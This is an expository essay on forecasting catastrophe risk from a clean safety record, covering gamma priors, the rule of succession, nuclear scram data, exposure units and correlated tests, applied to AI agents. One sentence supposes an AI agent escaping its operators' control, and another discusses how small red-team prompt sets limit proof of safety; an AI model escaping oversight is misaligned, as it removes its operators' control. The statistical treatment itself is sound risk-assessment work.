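# Forecasting catastrophe risk from a short, clean safety record

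## What a clean record can and cannot show

Engineers, insurers and regulators often have to estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened. Statisticians call this a zero-numerator problem because the number of failures is zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, repeat some ordinary examples: a surgeon with a perfect record, a vaccine trial without major side effects, and an airline that has never had a fatality. Forecasters face the same problem, with more at stake, when they must say how likely a catastrophe is from a new class of AI systems that has run for a year or two without one.

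In June 2013 the Canadian network CBC broadcast an exchange about the safety of a series of onshore gas pipeline joints. One speaker called their safety "absolute" because nobody had ever reported a failure at the site. An opponent answered that the risk might be very small but could never be zero. Breitung and Maes (2015) took up the exchange in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* and asked how small the risk might be.

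The speaker who said "absolute" did have a formula available. The usual estimate of a failure probability is the number of failures divided by the number of trials, which is zero for any number of joints without a failure. But the formula gives the same zero after ten clean joints as after ten thousand, which cannot be right. The zero also distorts later calculations. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026), a study of sudden disconnections on a power grid, notes that a power source with no disconnections in four years gets a rate of zero and so drops out of the risk calculation, however large the source is.

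### The chance of a clean record

Exposure, written T, is the amount of use in which the catastrophe could have happened, such as flights, reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), or hours of work by AI agents. The rate is the expected number of catastrophes per unit of exposure. The forecaster wants to know the rate, but knows only T and that the record is clean, meaning no catastrophe happened during that exposure.

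People confuse the expected number of accidents with the probability of at least one. *The risk of a major nuclear accident* (Lévêque, 2013) describes two French critics of nuclear power who, after the Fukushima accident, put the chance of a major accident in Europe within thirty years at more than 100%. They had multiplied 143 reactors by 30 years by an observed rate of about 0.0003 accidents per reactor-year and got 1.29. That is a sensible expected number of accidents, but the probability of at least one is 72%.

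To get from the expected number to the probability, cut the exposure into n thin slices, each with the same small chance of catastrophe, and suppose that what happens in one slice has no effect on the others. The chance of catastrophe in a slice is rate × T / n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − rate × T / n)^n. As the slices get thinner this settles on

chance of a clean record = exp(−rate × T),

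where exp(−x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x. An expected number of 1.29 gives a 28% chance of no accident, and the other 72% is the figure above. Statisticians call this formula the likelihood when they hold the record fixed and ask how the result changes with the rate. Here it is for five rates, each written as a multiple of 1/T:

| Rate | Chance of a clean record over exposure T |
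|---|---|
| 0.01/T | 99.0% |
| 0.1/T | 90.5% |
| 1/T | 36.8% |
| 3/T | 5.0% |
| 10/T | 0.005% |

If the catastrophe rate were 10/T, the chance of a clean record would be only about one in 22,000. A forecaster who sees a clean record can therefore more or less discard that rate, and should be very doubtful of 3/T. But a clean record does little to distinguish between lower rates. Rates of 0.1/T and 0.01/T differ by a factor of ten, yet the chance of a clean record is about 90% at the first and 99% at the second.

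Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise beliefs about the catastrophe rate after seeing a clean record. The forecaster starts with a prior, which spreads probability over the possible rates as judged before looking at the record. They multiply the prior probability of each rate by the chance of a clean record at that rate, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. The resulting spread is the posterior.

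Lévêque describes experiments in which people reason far better about such problems with counts than with percentages, so suppose there are 1,000 systems with a rate of 0.1/T and 1,000 with a rate of 3/T. After exposure T, about 905 of the low-rate systems and 50 of the high-rate ones still have clean records. The chance that a randomly chosen clean system has the high rate has fallen from 50% to about 5%. If the rates are instead 0.01/T and 0.1/T, about 990 and 905 systems still have clean records, and the chance that a randomly chosen clean system has the lower rate has risen from 50% to 52%.

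Conclusions from clean records should therefore be stated as upper limits on the accident rate. Kaplan and Garrick (1979), in *On the Use of a Bayesian Reasoning in Safety and Reliability Decisions*, studied rail shipments of spent nuclear fuel and concluded that the history of shipments made a release rate of one in 1,000 or more per shipment highly unlikely. A limit ten times lower requires ten times as much accident-free exposure. At an accident rate of one per 10,000 reactor-years, a record would have to run for 30,000 reactor-years before its chance of being clean fell to 5%. The world's reactors had accumulated about 14,000 in total when Lévêque wrote.

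### The gamma prior

Two candidate rates make a good illustration and a poor forecast, since the true rate could be anything above zero. The usual prior over all of them is the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers: the shape, a, and the prior exposure, b. It gives each rate a weight proportional to

rate^(a−1) × exp(−b × rate),

and its mean is a/b. Waller and Martz (1977), in *A Bayesian Zero-Failure (BAZE) Reliability Demonstration Testing Procedure*, adopted it for parts of nuclear reactor safety systems. They cite an earlier investigation of 32 kinds of equipment in which a gamma curve fitted the data adequately in 29.

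Convenience counts for at least as much as fit. The likelihood of a clean record, exp(−rate × T), has the same form as the last factor in the prior, so multiplying the two just adds the exponents:

rate^(a−1) × exp(−(b + T) × rate).

The posterior is another gamma distribution, with the same shape a and exposure b + T. (With x catastrophes on the record, the shape would be a + x.) The posterior mean is a/(b + T), which is never zero, so the pipeline joints and the quiet power sources still have some estimated risk.

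Usually the forecaster needs the chance of a catastrophe over some coming stretch of exposure, t. For any one rate, the chance that the stretch is clean is exp(−rate × t). Averaging that over the posterior adds t to the exposure in the same way as the record added T, and the average comes out as ((b + T)/(b + T + t))^a. Hence

chance of at least one catastrophe in the next t = 1 − ((b + T)/(b + T + t))^a.

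Three forecasters each expect 0.1 catastrophes a year and differ only in how sure they are of that estimate. They then observe one year without a catastrophe.

| Prior (a; b in years) | Mean rate before | Mean rate after | Chance of catastrophe in a year, before | Chance in the next year, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10; 100 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| 1; 10 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 9.1% | 8.3% |
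| 0.1; 1 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 6.7% | 4.0% |

The clean year multiplies the mean rate by b/(b + T). This cuts it by 1% for the forecaster with a prior exposure of 100 years and by half for the one with a prior exposure of one year. The chance of at least one catastrophe also starts lower in the bottom row, at 6.7%, although the mean rate is the same. With a small shape, most of the probability is on rates close to zero, and a little is on rates so high that several catastrophes would come in one year. A year with several catastrophes adds several to the mean but counts only once toward the chance of at least one.

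The forecaster in the bottom row learns most from the clean year because they thought the system was probably either very safe or very dangerous, and a very dangerous one would likely have caused a catastrophe during the year. A forecaster who was already sure the rate was close to 0.1 learns little from one clean year. Whether a year or two without a catastrophe is strong evidence or almost none therefore depends on b, which has to come from outside the record.

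### Pseudo-data

Waller and Martz interpret the prior as the result of an imaginary earlier test, with *a* "pseudo failures" in *b* "pseudo hours". Updating then adds the real exposure to the imagined exposure. Restating the prior as pseudo-data is useful because it puts the forecaster's opinion in the same units as the evidence.

Their worked example shows how little of the total can come from the test. An engineer believes there is a 5% chance that a component's failure rate is below 8.5 per 100 million hours and a 5% chance that it is above 4.8 per million hours. That opinion corresponds to a gamma prior with a = 1 and b of about 600,000 hours, or one pseudo-failure in 600,000 pseudo-hours. To be 70% sure that the rate is under 2 per million hours, the engineer needs a test of 1,987 hours without a failure. The claim then rests on about 602,000 hours, all but 1,987 of which come from the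 engineer's judgement. Before the test starts, the same formulas give a 99.7% chance of passing.

Waller and Martz check how much the assurance depends on the engineer's range. If the chance of falling beyond each end of the range were 10% instead of 5%, the assurance after the test would be 66%, and if it were 2.5%, the assurance would be 75%. Both variants change only how much probability lies outside the range, not where the range sits. If the engineer had set the whole range ten times too low, the prior exposure should have been 60,000 hours, and the same clean test would leave an assurance of about 12%.

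Turning somebody else's estimate into pseudo-data also takes judgement, and in the following example that choice mattered far more than the record did. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the frequency of core melt, the overheating accident that destroys a reactor's fuel, at 5 per 100,000 reactor-years, with an upper bound of 30. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, in *How Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents*, restate the study as one accident in 3,500 reactor-years, which gives a mean of about 29 per 100,000, close to the upper bound. Martz (1979), in *On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method*, fitted one of his priors to the study's median and upper bound and got 0.8 accidents in 10,000 reactor-years, a mean of 8.0 per 100,000. Adding the American record of the time, 310 reactor-years without a core melt, lowered his mean only to 7.8.

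None of this justifies hiding the prior or deliberately making it more cautious. Winkler and his colleagues hold that "it is better to be candid than conservative." They recommend putting all the available information into the prior and considering the uncertainty in the whole posterior instead of one cautious number.

### From reactors and airliners to AI

The formulas assume a constant rate, which is hard to defend for AI, although *A reliability data aggregation method for fusion-oriented research facilities* (2026) makes the same assumption for another young technology with incomplete data. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of AI development, makes the hazard depend on how capable the systems are, how fast capability is rising and how much safety research has accumulated, so a clean record from last year's systems may be a poor guide to next year's. In that model,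 a year of safety research cuts the later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been, but *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in such units. Records of lesser harms don't provide a rate either. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites 149 recorded incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, but AI use also grew over those years, and the counts aren't adjusted for it. There is also no base rate, the average rate among comparable past cases, because there has been no AI catastrophe. Airliners and nuclear reactors serve as tests because they too began with few machines and short records, and their later accidents are now known. Concorde flew passengers for more than two decades before its only fatal crash, and core melts have been more frequent than the experts calculated.

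*What To Do When Nothing Has Happened* (Freeman, 2011) identifies thirteen ways to assign a frequency to an event that has not happened. Four matter most here, and they differ chiefly in where a and b come from. The rule of succession adds only a small, standard amount of pseudo-data to the record, which gives Breitung and Maes an estimate of 1/(n + 2) for n joints without a failure. The reference-class method takes the starting estimate, a/b, from past cases that resemble the new system, but leaves b itself open. Actuarial credibility, which comes from insurance, averages a system's own record with the base rate and gives the record more weight as exposure grows. A hierarchical prior gets both a and b from how widely the rate varies across related systems.

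## Defining the catastrophe and counting the exposure

A safety record is clean only under a particular definition of the catastrophe. In 1979 an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania melted part of a reactor's core, but the steel vessel around the core held. In *Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability*, the physicist H. W. Lewis (1984) still counted no core melts in American reactors. He took an approximation to the 1975 Reactor Safety Study as his prior and updated it only on the absence of a melt. This lowered the mean probability of a melt by a factor of 2 to 4, though he offered the calculation to illustrate the method, not to argue for the lower figure. In *Core-Melt Probability Update*, Lewis (1988) specified that a core melt meant "core on the floor", which excludes the Three Mile Island accident.

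If the definition had included melting inside the vessel, the record would have contained one event. With a gamma prior, one event raises the shape from a to a + 1, which multiplies the estimated rate by (a + 1)/a. That factor is 2.25 for Martz's prior of 0.8 accidents in 10,000 reactor-years and 11 for a prior with a shape of 0.1. The forecaster who learned most from a clean year in the earlier example had a shape of 0.1, so the choice of definition also changes that forecaster's estimate the most.

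Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979), in *Reply to "On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method"*, thought it wrong to treat Three Mile Island as just another statistical point, scored as a one or a zero. They preferred to ask experts how the accident had changed their beliefs and use the answers as the likelihood. This keeps more of the information from the accident, but outsiders can check a count more easily than an expert's change of mind.

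The definition should also specify severity. *Anticipated Transients Without Scram for Light Water Reactors* (1978), a report by the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, cites the Reactor Safety Study's estimate that only about 2% of core melts would cause any early deaths. On that estimate, the probability of a core melt is about fifty times the probability of a core melt with early deaths. The term "AI catastrophe" is at least as loose as "core melt". It could mean an agent that kills a hundred people, or one that escapes its operators' control and does no harm before they shut it down.

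In his second paper, Lewis found that the probability of no melt so far stays large for longer than one might guess, because each clean year lowers the estimated risk for later years. For example, a prior with a shape of 1 and a prior exposure of 10 years has a mean of 0.1 catastrophes a year. If the rate were known to be exactly 0.1, the chance of 30 clean years would be 5%. With the prior it is 25%, because the rate may well be much lower than 0.1. Thirty clean years would not greatly surprise a forecaster with this prior, and would not show that the prior was wrong.

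### One failure in 7,908, or none in 114,332

Counting trials can be as contentious as counting events. When something goes wrong in a nuclear reactor, such as a turbine stopping, the protection system shuts the reactor down by pushing control rods into the core, which engineers call a scram. In the 1970s the NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body, disagreed about how often a scram would fail. A 1977 article in EPRI's journal called the issue a "nonproblem" in its title, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*. Apostolakis and Mosleh pointed out that, from the same experience, the NRC found one failure in 7,908 trials, while EPRI offered several readings, including no failures in 114,332 tests.

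The one failure happened at Kahl, a small German reactor with an American-designed scram system. The relay manufacturer had moved to a new plant and not heated a protective coating enough. In service the coils warmed the coating, which hardened and stuck the contacts closed, so the relays could no longer trigger a shutdown. Every relay had the same fault. Staff had tested the new set before restarting the reactor, but the fault took about two weeks of operation to develop.

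EPRI dropped Kahl from the count because the manufacturer had since fixed the process, a principle it called "rectifiability". The NRC staff replied that if a system can fail in ten ways, each with a rate of one per 10,000 reactor-years, one of the ten will probably show up within the first 1,000 reactor-years, and fixing it removes only a tenth of the total risk. They were right to worry about the other ways. On 22 and 25 February 1983, the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey failed to shut down automatically, according to the NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant*. Poor maintenance had worn the relays that open the two trip breakers. Operators shut the reactor down by hand both times, so whether Salem counts as a failed scram again depends on the definition.

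The trial counts differed even more than the failure counts. About 75,000 of EPRI's trials were estimated scrams on naval reactors. The NRC staff left these out because the data were secret and because, after reviewing naval practice, they thought EPRI had misread it. The staff worked from nearly 700 reactor-years of commercial operation and assumed monthly tests. (At twelve tests a year, 7,908 trials come to 659 reactor-years.) EPRI objected in *Comments on Draft Volume 4 of NUREG-0460* (1980) that real plants tested at least eight times as often. The staff replied that if tests cannot detect, say, one in ten of the faults that disable a whole system, running them more often will not help much.

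At 50% confidence, the NRC staff estimated 11 failed scrams per 100,000 demands and EPRI estimated 0.3. The staff traced a factor of two in that gap to an error in EPRI's calculation, then settled on a working figure of 3 to allow for better systems in future. With about six serious disturbances per reactor-year, that gives roughly 2 failed scrams in 10,000 reactor-years, against a target of one in a million. EPRI's figure, after the correction and with its own forecast of three disturbances a year, gives about 18 in a million, which is also above the target. Apostolakis and Mosleh concluded from this disagreement that judgement enters the likelihood as well as the prior.

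### The unit of exposure

EPRI treated each demand on the scram system as a separate chance to fail. The NRC staff assumed that faults arise at a steady rate over time and stay hidden until a test or a real demand exposes them. The relay failures at Kahl fit the staff's model better. The relays failed because they had been warm for two weeks, so a hundred more tests on the first day would have found nothing.

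When use of a technology is growing, the unit of exposure can affect a risk forecast more than the safety record does. Suppose a company launches a service with AI agents, and three forecasters each put the chance of a catastrophe in the first year at 9.1%. Each uses a gamma prior with a shape of 1 and a prior exposure of ten times the first year's use, but one measures use in calendar years, one in copies of the agent running for a year, and one in hours of work. The service starts with 1,000 copies and a million hours of work a year. The number of copies then doubles every year, and the hours triple. After two years without a catastrophe, the forecasters put the chance of one in the third year at 7.7%, 23.5% and 39.1%, respectively.

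| Unit | Prior exposure (b) | Clean record (T) | Coming year (t) | Chance of catastrophe in the coming year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 10 | 2 | 1 | 7.7% |
| Copy-years | 10,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 23.5% |
| Hours of work | 10 million | 4 million | 9 million | 39.1% |

Only the forecaster who counts calendar years has become less worried. By the other two forecasters' measures, the coming year contains more exposure than the whole record, and this growth raises their estimates of the risk by more than the clean record lowers them.

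The best unit of exposure is the one whose doubling would double the expected number of catastrophes. If each task carries its own small risk, that unit is tasks, or hours if tasks vary a lot in length. If the danger comes from outsiders trying to steal or misuse the system, calendar time may be a better unit, since their attempts don't depend on how much customers use it. A flaw that every copy shares is harder to account for, because the thousandth copy may add hardly any new risk. Whatever the unit, T should include only exposure in which the catastrophe could have happened. For a record of handling dangerous things safely, that excludes hours an agent spent without access to anything dangerous.

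How much a unit of exposure tests a system can also change with age. In EPRI's survey, older plants had nearly 20 disturbances a year when they were new and about six later on, so a reactor's first year tested its shutdown system about as much as three later years. A forecaster who has data from only the first year or two of a technology should ask whether those years were unusually rough or, because users were cautious and tasks easy, unusually gentle.

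### A thousand runs of one program

The formula for a clean record assumes that what happens in one slice of exposure doesn't affect the others. Software often violates this assumption, and Salako and Zhao (2022) give several reasons in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. A failure can corrupt the program's internal state and make another failure more likely. The environment can become hostile and stay that way, as when a self-driving car meets a sudden change in road conditions. A program can also fail on a family of similar inputs, which tend to arrive together.

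In a companion paper, Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two numbers: x, the chance that any given run fails, and λ, the chance that a run fails if the one before it failed. When λ equals x the runs are independent. When λ is higher, failures come in bursts with an average length of 1/(1 − λ) runs. The chance that n runs are all clean is

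(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n−1).

For small x this is close to exp(−x × (1 + (n − 1)(1 − λ))). Set beside exp(−rate × T), it shows that n correlated runs say about as much about x as 1 + (n − 1)(1 − λ) independent runs would. This is their effective sample size. Here it is for 1,000 clean runs, with the chance of getting such a record from a program that fails in 3 runs out of 1,000:

| Chance that a failure follows a failure (λ) | Effective number of runs | Chance of 1,000 clean runs if x = 0.003 |
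|---|---|---|
| 0.003 (independent) | 1,000 | 5% |
| 0.5 | about 500 | 22% |
| 0.9 | about 101 | 74% |
| 0.99 | about 11 | 97% |
| 1 | 1 | 99.7% |

If the runs are independent, a clean record of 1,000 runs is good evidence against a program that fails this often. At λ = 0.99 it is almost no evidence, because the program's failures come in bursts of a hundred, and most stretches of 1,000 runs contain none. At λ = 1 every run has the same outcome as the first, so the other 999 add no evidence.

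The discount applies to claims about x, the share of all runs that would fail across every condition the program might meet. It barely affects a forecast of whether the next 1,000 runs *under the same conditions* will be clean, because bursts will start as rarely as they did before. It matters when users give the program new kinds of work. A forecaster should therefore count the different kinds of task, user and setting in the record, and treat a thousand near-identical runs as closer to one test than to a thousand.

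Nobody knows λ in advance, so Salako and Zhao let an assessor doubt that runs are independent without ruling it out. They gave the assessor a 5% prior probability that the runs were positively correlated, then calculated the lowest confidence in the program consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs. As clean runs accumulated, that confidence rose, peaked and then fell towards zero. After enough clean runs, the most likely remaining explanations are that the tests were too easy or that the checks on the results were missing failures. This is a worst case, in which all of the doubt is placed where it lowers confidence most, and the result changes if the assessor thinks the program may have no faults. With a 70% prior probability of no faults and a 5% prior probability of positive correlation, confidence levels off at about 93% under their formula.

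### Missing reports

A record also looks clean when nobody reported the catastrophe. If each catastrophe has a chance d of reaching the record, the chance of a clean record becomes exp(−d × rate × T), so the effective exposure is only d × T. For example, if half of all catastrophes are reported, two clean years provide the same evidence as one clean year with full reporting.

A clean record is even weaker evidence when the forecaster isn't sure that the reporting works at all. If there is a 10% chance that it catches nothing, the chance of a clean record never drops below 10%, however high the rate. At a rate of 10/T, the chance is about one in ten, compared with one in 22,000 under perfect reporting. In the earlier example of equal numbers of systems at 0.1/T and 3/T, this doubt raises the chance that a system with a clean record has the higher rate from 5% to 14%.

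A reactor meltdown would rarely go unnoticed. With AI systems, attribution is more likely to fail than detection, since investigators may record a failed power grid or an emptied bank without learning that an AI agent contributed. If reports usually take three months to surface, T should exclude the latest three months of exposure.

### Records that only survivors can read

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that history looks safer than it was because people can only observe a past that humanity survived. In their simplest model, a catastrophe such as a giant volcanic eruption has probability P of happening in some past period, and humanity has probability Q of surviving it. Given that humanity survived, the probability that the catastrophe happened is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is 1/11, which understates P by a factor of 5.5. The understatement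 grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and they conclude that "we should have no confidence" in estimates from history for events certain to kill everyone.

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The figure of 5.5 describes what survivors will see if the true rate is one half. A forecaster needs to know what the rate is likely to be, given what survivors see. Suppose, using the same numbers, that eruptions happen in half of all periods on a million violent planets and in one period out of eleven on a million quiet ones, and that nine eruptions in ten end all life. After eleven periods, about 1,400 violent planets and 391,000 quiet ones still have life. Survivors on a violent planet are about four times as likely as those on a quiet one to find exactly one eruption in their past. But so few violent planets still have life that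 only about 540 of them have observers with that history, against 38,600 quiet ones. An observer who finds one eruption in eleven periods should therefore favour the quiet planet by about 72 to 1. Someone who got one head in eleven coin tosses would favour a one-in-eleven coin over a fair one by the same margin.

The disagreement is over whether our own survival counts as evidence. In a passage Thomas quotes, Tegmark and Bostrom held in 2005 that it does not, since observers would find themselves in a lucky situation however often disasters struck. Thomas compares this to fishing with a wide-meshed net. A catch of only big fish is no evidence about small ones if the mesh could never have held them. But if someone had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, its wide mesh would be evidence that there were no small fish. In the same way, he argues, the existence of any observers is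 evidence of a low disaster rate. He expects dispute over the step about how to reason when the number of observers depends on chance. The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* also concludes that the naive estimate is probably acceptable.

Correcting for selection often changes the estimate little. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses humanity's 200,000 years of survival to put the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes below one in 14,000. It then supposes that people had to pass some further step, such as language or science, before they could observe anything. If the step came by chance at a constant rate, the limits change by less than a factor of two, because survivors in a very dangerous world would have passed it early and would see a short history. The result changes substantially only if the step took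 a very long and nearly fixed time, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find implausible. Thomas thinks even this correction is unnecessary. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that survival so far offers no similar guarantee about the risks from new technology.

For most forecasts about AI, it hardly matters that forecasters can only observe a history they survived. In the model of Ćirković and colleagues, the true risk is at most 1/Q times the estimate, where Q is the probability that forecasters would survive the catastrophe. If they would survive nine times out of ten, the true risk is at most 11% higher than the estimate. Ordinary selection bias deserves more attention. Thomas describes a man who seeks out ten people aged 100 on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. That shows nothing about the diet, though it would if he had chosen the ten at random when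 they were young. A forecaster makes the same mistake by choosing to study an AI system because it is still in service, after its operators have withdrawn the ones that went wrong.

### What to write down before any calculation

1. The event, in words that two strangers would apply in the same way, with a ruling on borderline cases such as a partial melt or a failure that an operator caught in time.
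2. The systems and dates that the record covers, whether a new model version starts a new record, and any exposure left out because the catastrophe could not have happened in it.
3. The unit of exposure and the reason for it, with the record (T) and the forecast period (t) both in that unit.
4. The rule, if there is one, for dropping an event after a repair. Write it before looking at which events it would drop.
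5. The number of clearly different conditions in the record, next to the raw number of runs.
6. The chance that a catastrophe would have reached the record, the usual delay, and the chance that the reporting does not work at all.
7. How the system came to the forecaster's attention, and whether it would have done so with a bad record.

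## Estimating from the record alone: the rule of succession and its variants

Once forecasters have defined the event and the exposure, they need a prior, and the simplest rules supply one without drawing on evidence from other technologies. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published the oldest of these rules in 1774. Suppose a system has come through n trials without a catastrophe, and each trial had the same unknown chance p of causing one. Laplace used a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the trials.

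The chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n, so after the record each value of p carries that weight. The chance of a catastrophe on the next trial is the average of p under those weights:

∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

The second integral is 1/(n + 1). The first is 1/(n + 1) − 1/(n + 2), or 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). Dividing gives Laplace's rule of succession:

chance of a catastrophe on the next trial = 1/(n + 2).

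Ten clean trials leave a risk of 1 in 12. In pseudo-data, Laplace's prior is worth two imaginary trials, one clean and one catastrophic.

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), Laplace applied the rule to 5,000 years of sunrises and gave odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise the next day. Later writers ridiculed him for it, but *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell 1989) points out that they usually leave out his next sentence, which says that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what makes the sun rise. Richard Price, who published Bayes's work posthumously, had already warned that such calculations suppose "a previous total ignorance of nature". The English logician Augustus De Morgan called the rule's probabilities that a pattern will continue "merely minima" that other knowledge could raise. For a safety record, 1/(n + 2) would then be a maximum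 risk, but only if the other knowledge is reassuring.

Under Laplace's rule, a catastrophe is also certain to happen eventually, because the chance that the next z trials are all clean, (n + 1)/(n + z + 1), shrinks to zero as z grows. In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed giving half the prior probability to the possibility that the event can never happen. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) shows that the risk on the next trial is then 1/(n + 2)². After ten clean trials, that risk is 1 in 144, and the chance that the next eleven are clean is 96%, compared with 50% under Laplace's rule. This improvement depends on the prior of one half, and few people would give a new class of AI a 50% chance of being incapable of catastrophe. If a forecaster gives that possibility a 1% chance instead, the risk on the next trial after ten clean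 ones is 7.5%, hardly lower than Laplace's 8.3%.

### Four numbers from one record

Another common default is the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight than the uniform prior on values of p near 0 and 1, reflecting the idea that many events either nearly always happen or nearly never do. Using it is equivalent to adding half a catastrophe and half a clean trial to the record, so the estimated risk after n clean trials is 0.5/(n + 1), or about 1/(2n).

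The rule of three needs no prior. It gives the risk at which a clean record of n trials would have only a 5% chance, which is about 3/n. The rate of 3/T in the first section was found the same way. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for any n above 30.

Here is what each number comes to for 167 clean trials, the size of a medical example discussed below.

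| Number | Formula | After 167 clean trials | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1/(n + 2) | 0.59% | How likely is a catastrophe on the next trial, if every p was equally likely at the start? |
| Jeffreys | 1/(2n + 2) | 0.30% | How likely is it, if p was probably close to 0 or 1? |
| Rule of three | 3/n | 1.8% | Above what risk would a clean record have been surprising? |
| Quigley, Revie and Dawson | 2/(5n) | 0.24% | What single estimate keeps the largest expected error as small as possible? |

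The rule of three is often taken to mean that the risk has a 95% chance of being below 3/n, which is true only with a suitable prior. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* shows that the uniform prior gives this result. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found that only one other common default prior does so, and under the Jeffreys prior the 95% point is about 1.9/n. Some users also take three as a reasonable limit on the number of events in a future run, which Tuyl and colleagues call a mistake. The rule limits the average number of events, and the actual number can exceed that average. With a uniform prior, n clean trials leave a 6% chance of four or more events in the next n.

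Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, object that 3/n is a worst case and a poor best estimate. They imagine a hospital that has changed how it treats sepsis. Nationally, better treatment would have prevented one death per 100 patients. The hospital has treated 50 patients since the change without a preventable death. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 6%, while their formula gives 0.8%, which they count as an improvement on the national 1%. But at the national rate, a hospital that had changed nothing would also have no preventable deaths among 50 patients about 60% of the time. Their figure is a fair estimate of the risk but very weak evidence that the change worked.

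Combining several upper bounds can compound their pessimism, but multiplying them can understate the risk. Suppose an AI agent can do serious harm only if an automatic filter and a human reviewer both fail, and each has passed 1,000 tests without a failure. The upper bound on each failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives nine in a million, which assumes that the filter and reviewer fail independently. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, cites a bound that allows for a shared cause of failure. That bound is about 3 in 2,000, the same as for 2,000 clean tests of the whole system.

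Small samples also limit tests of AI models. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance of passing StrongREJECT, a set of 313 dangerous requests, with no harmful answers. Reducing that chance to under 5% would take about 3,000 prompts. The largest set the paper reviews has 2,100, and a clean result on it gives an upper bound of 0.14%, or one in 701, on the rate of harmful answers.

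### Years, months and days

Laplace's rule needs trials, and a year of operation doesn't come divided into them. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, written for the research group Epoch AI, imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One counts the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3. The other counts ten one-year trials and gets 11/21. The same thing happens to a forecaster with one clean year of AI use:

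| Length of one trial | Chance of catastrophe in the first year, before any record | Chance in the second year, after a clean first |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 50% | 33% |
| A month | 92% | 48% |
| A day | 99.7% | 49.9% |

The system is the same in every row. The uniform prior gives each trial a 50% chance of catastrophe before any evidence, so dividing a year into twelve trials makes the prior chance of catastrophe that year much higher than treating it as one trial. The rule of three avoids this problem because it gives the same rate either way, 3 per year or 0.25 per month.

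Sevilla and Erdil look for a prior on the catastrophe rate that stays the same when the unit of time changes. The only such prior weights each rate in proportion to 1/rate, so rates between 0.01 and 0.1 a year get as much weight as rates between 0.1 and 1. Switching to months divides every rate by twelve but doesn't change this pattern. With a clean record, however, so much weight lies near zero that the estimated chance of a catastrophe is exactly zero, a result these rules are meant to avoid.

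They repair it by adding one imaginary event. In the gamma terms used earlier, the shape becomes 1 and the prior exposure 0, and the formula for a coming stretch t reduces to

chance of at least one catastrophe in the next t = t/(T + t).

Laplace's rule gives the same formula as the trials become infinitely short. After one clean year, the chance of a catastrophe in the next year is 50%, and after two it is 33%. After two clean years, the chance is 4% for the next month and 83% for the next ten years.

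The choice of prior matters less when the record contains events. Sevilla and Erdil estimate the chance of another earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile within seven and a half years. Using the last three such earthquakes, the 1/rate prior gives 62% and Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 76%. Using the last 14, which go back to 1906, the 1/rate prior gives 56% and Laplace's rule, this time with yearly trials, gives about 60%. The prior therefore has the most influence on forecasts from a clean record, which has no events to check it against.

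The new formula also requires choosing a measure of exposure. For the AI service in the previous section, whose use grew quickly over two clean years, t/(T + t) gives a 33% chance of catastrophe in the third year if exposure is measured in calendar time, 57% if it is measured in copies of the agent, and 69% if it is measured in hours of work.

### A new drug and 167 patients

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, shows how a little outside knowledge changes these estimates. The standard contrast agent, which radiologists inject to make scans clearer, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients (0.15%). None of the first 167 patients given a new agent had a serious reaction.

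The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk. Default priors give different limits. As the forecaster reduces equal pseudo-counts of reactions and non-reactions from one each towards zero, the 95% upper limit falls from 1.8% towards zero. With only ten patients, the limit would range from near zero to 23.8%. Winkler and his colleagues conclude that nobody can call such an analysis objective. All of these priors also put half their probability on the new agent harming more than half of the patients, which no radiologist would believe.

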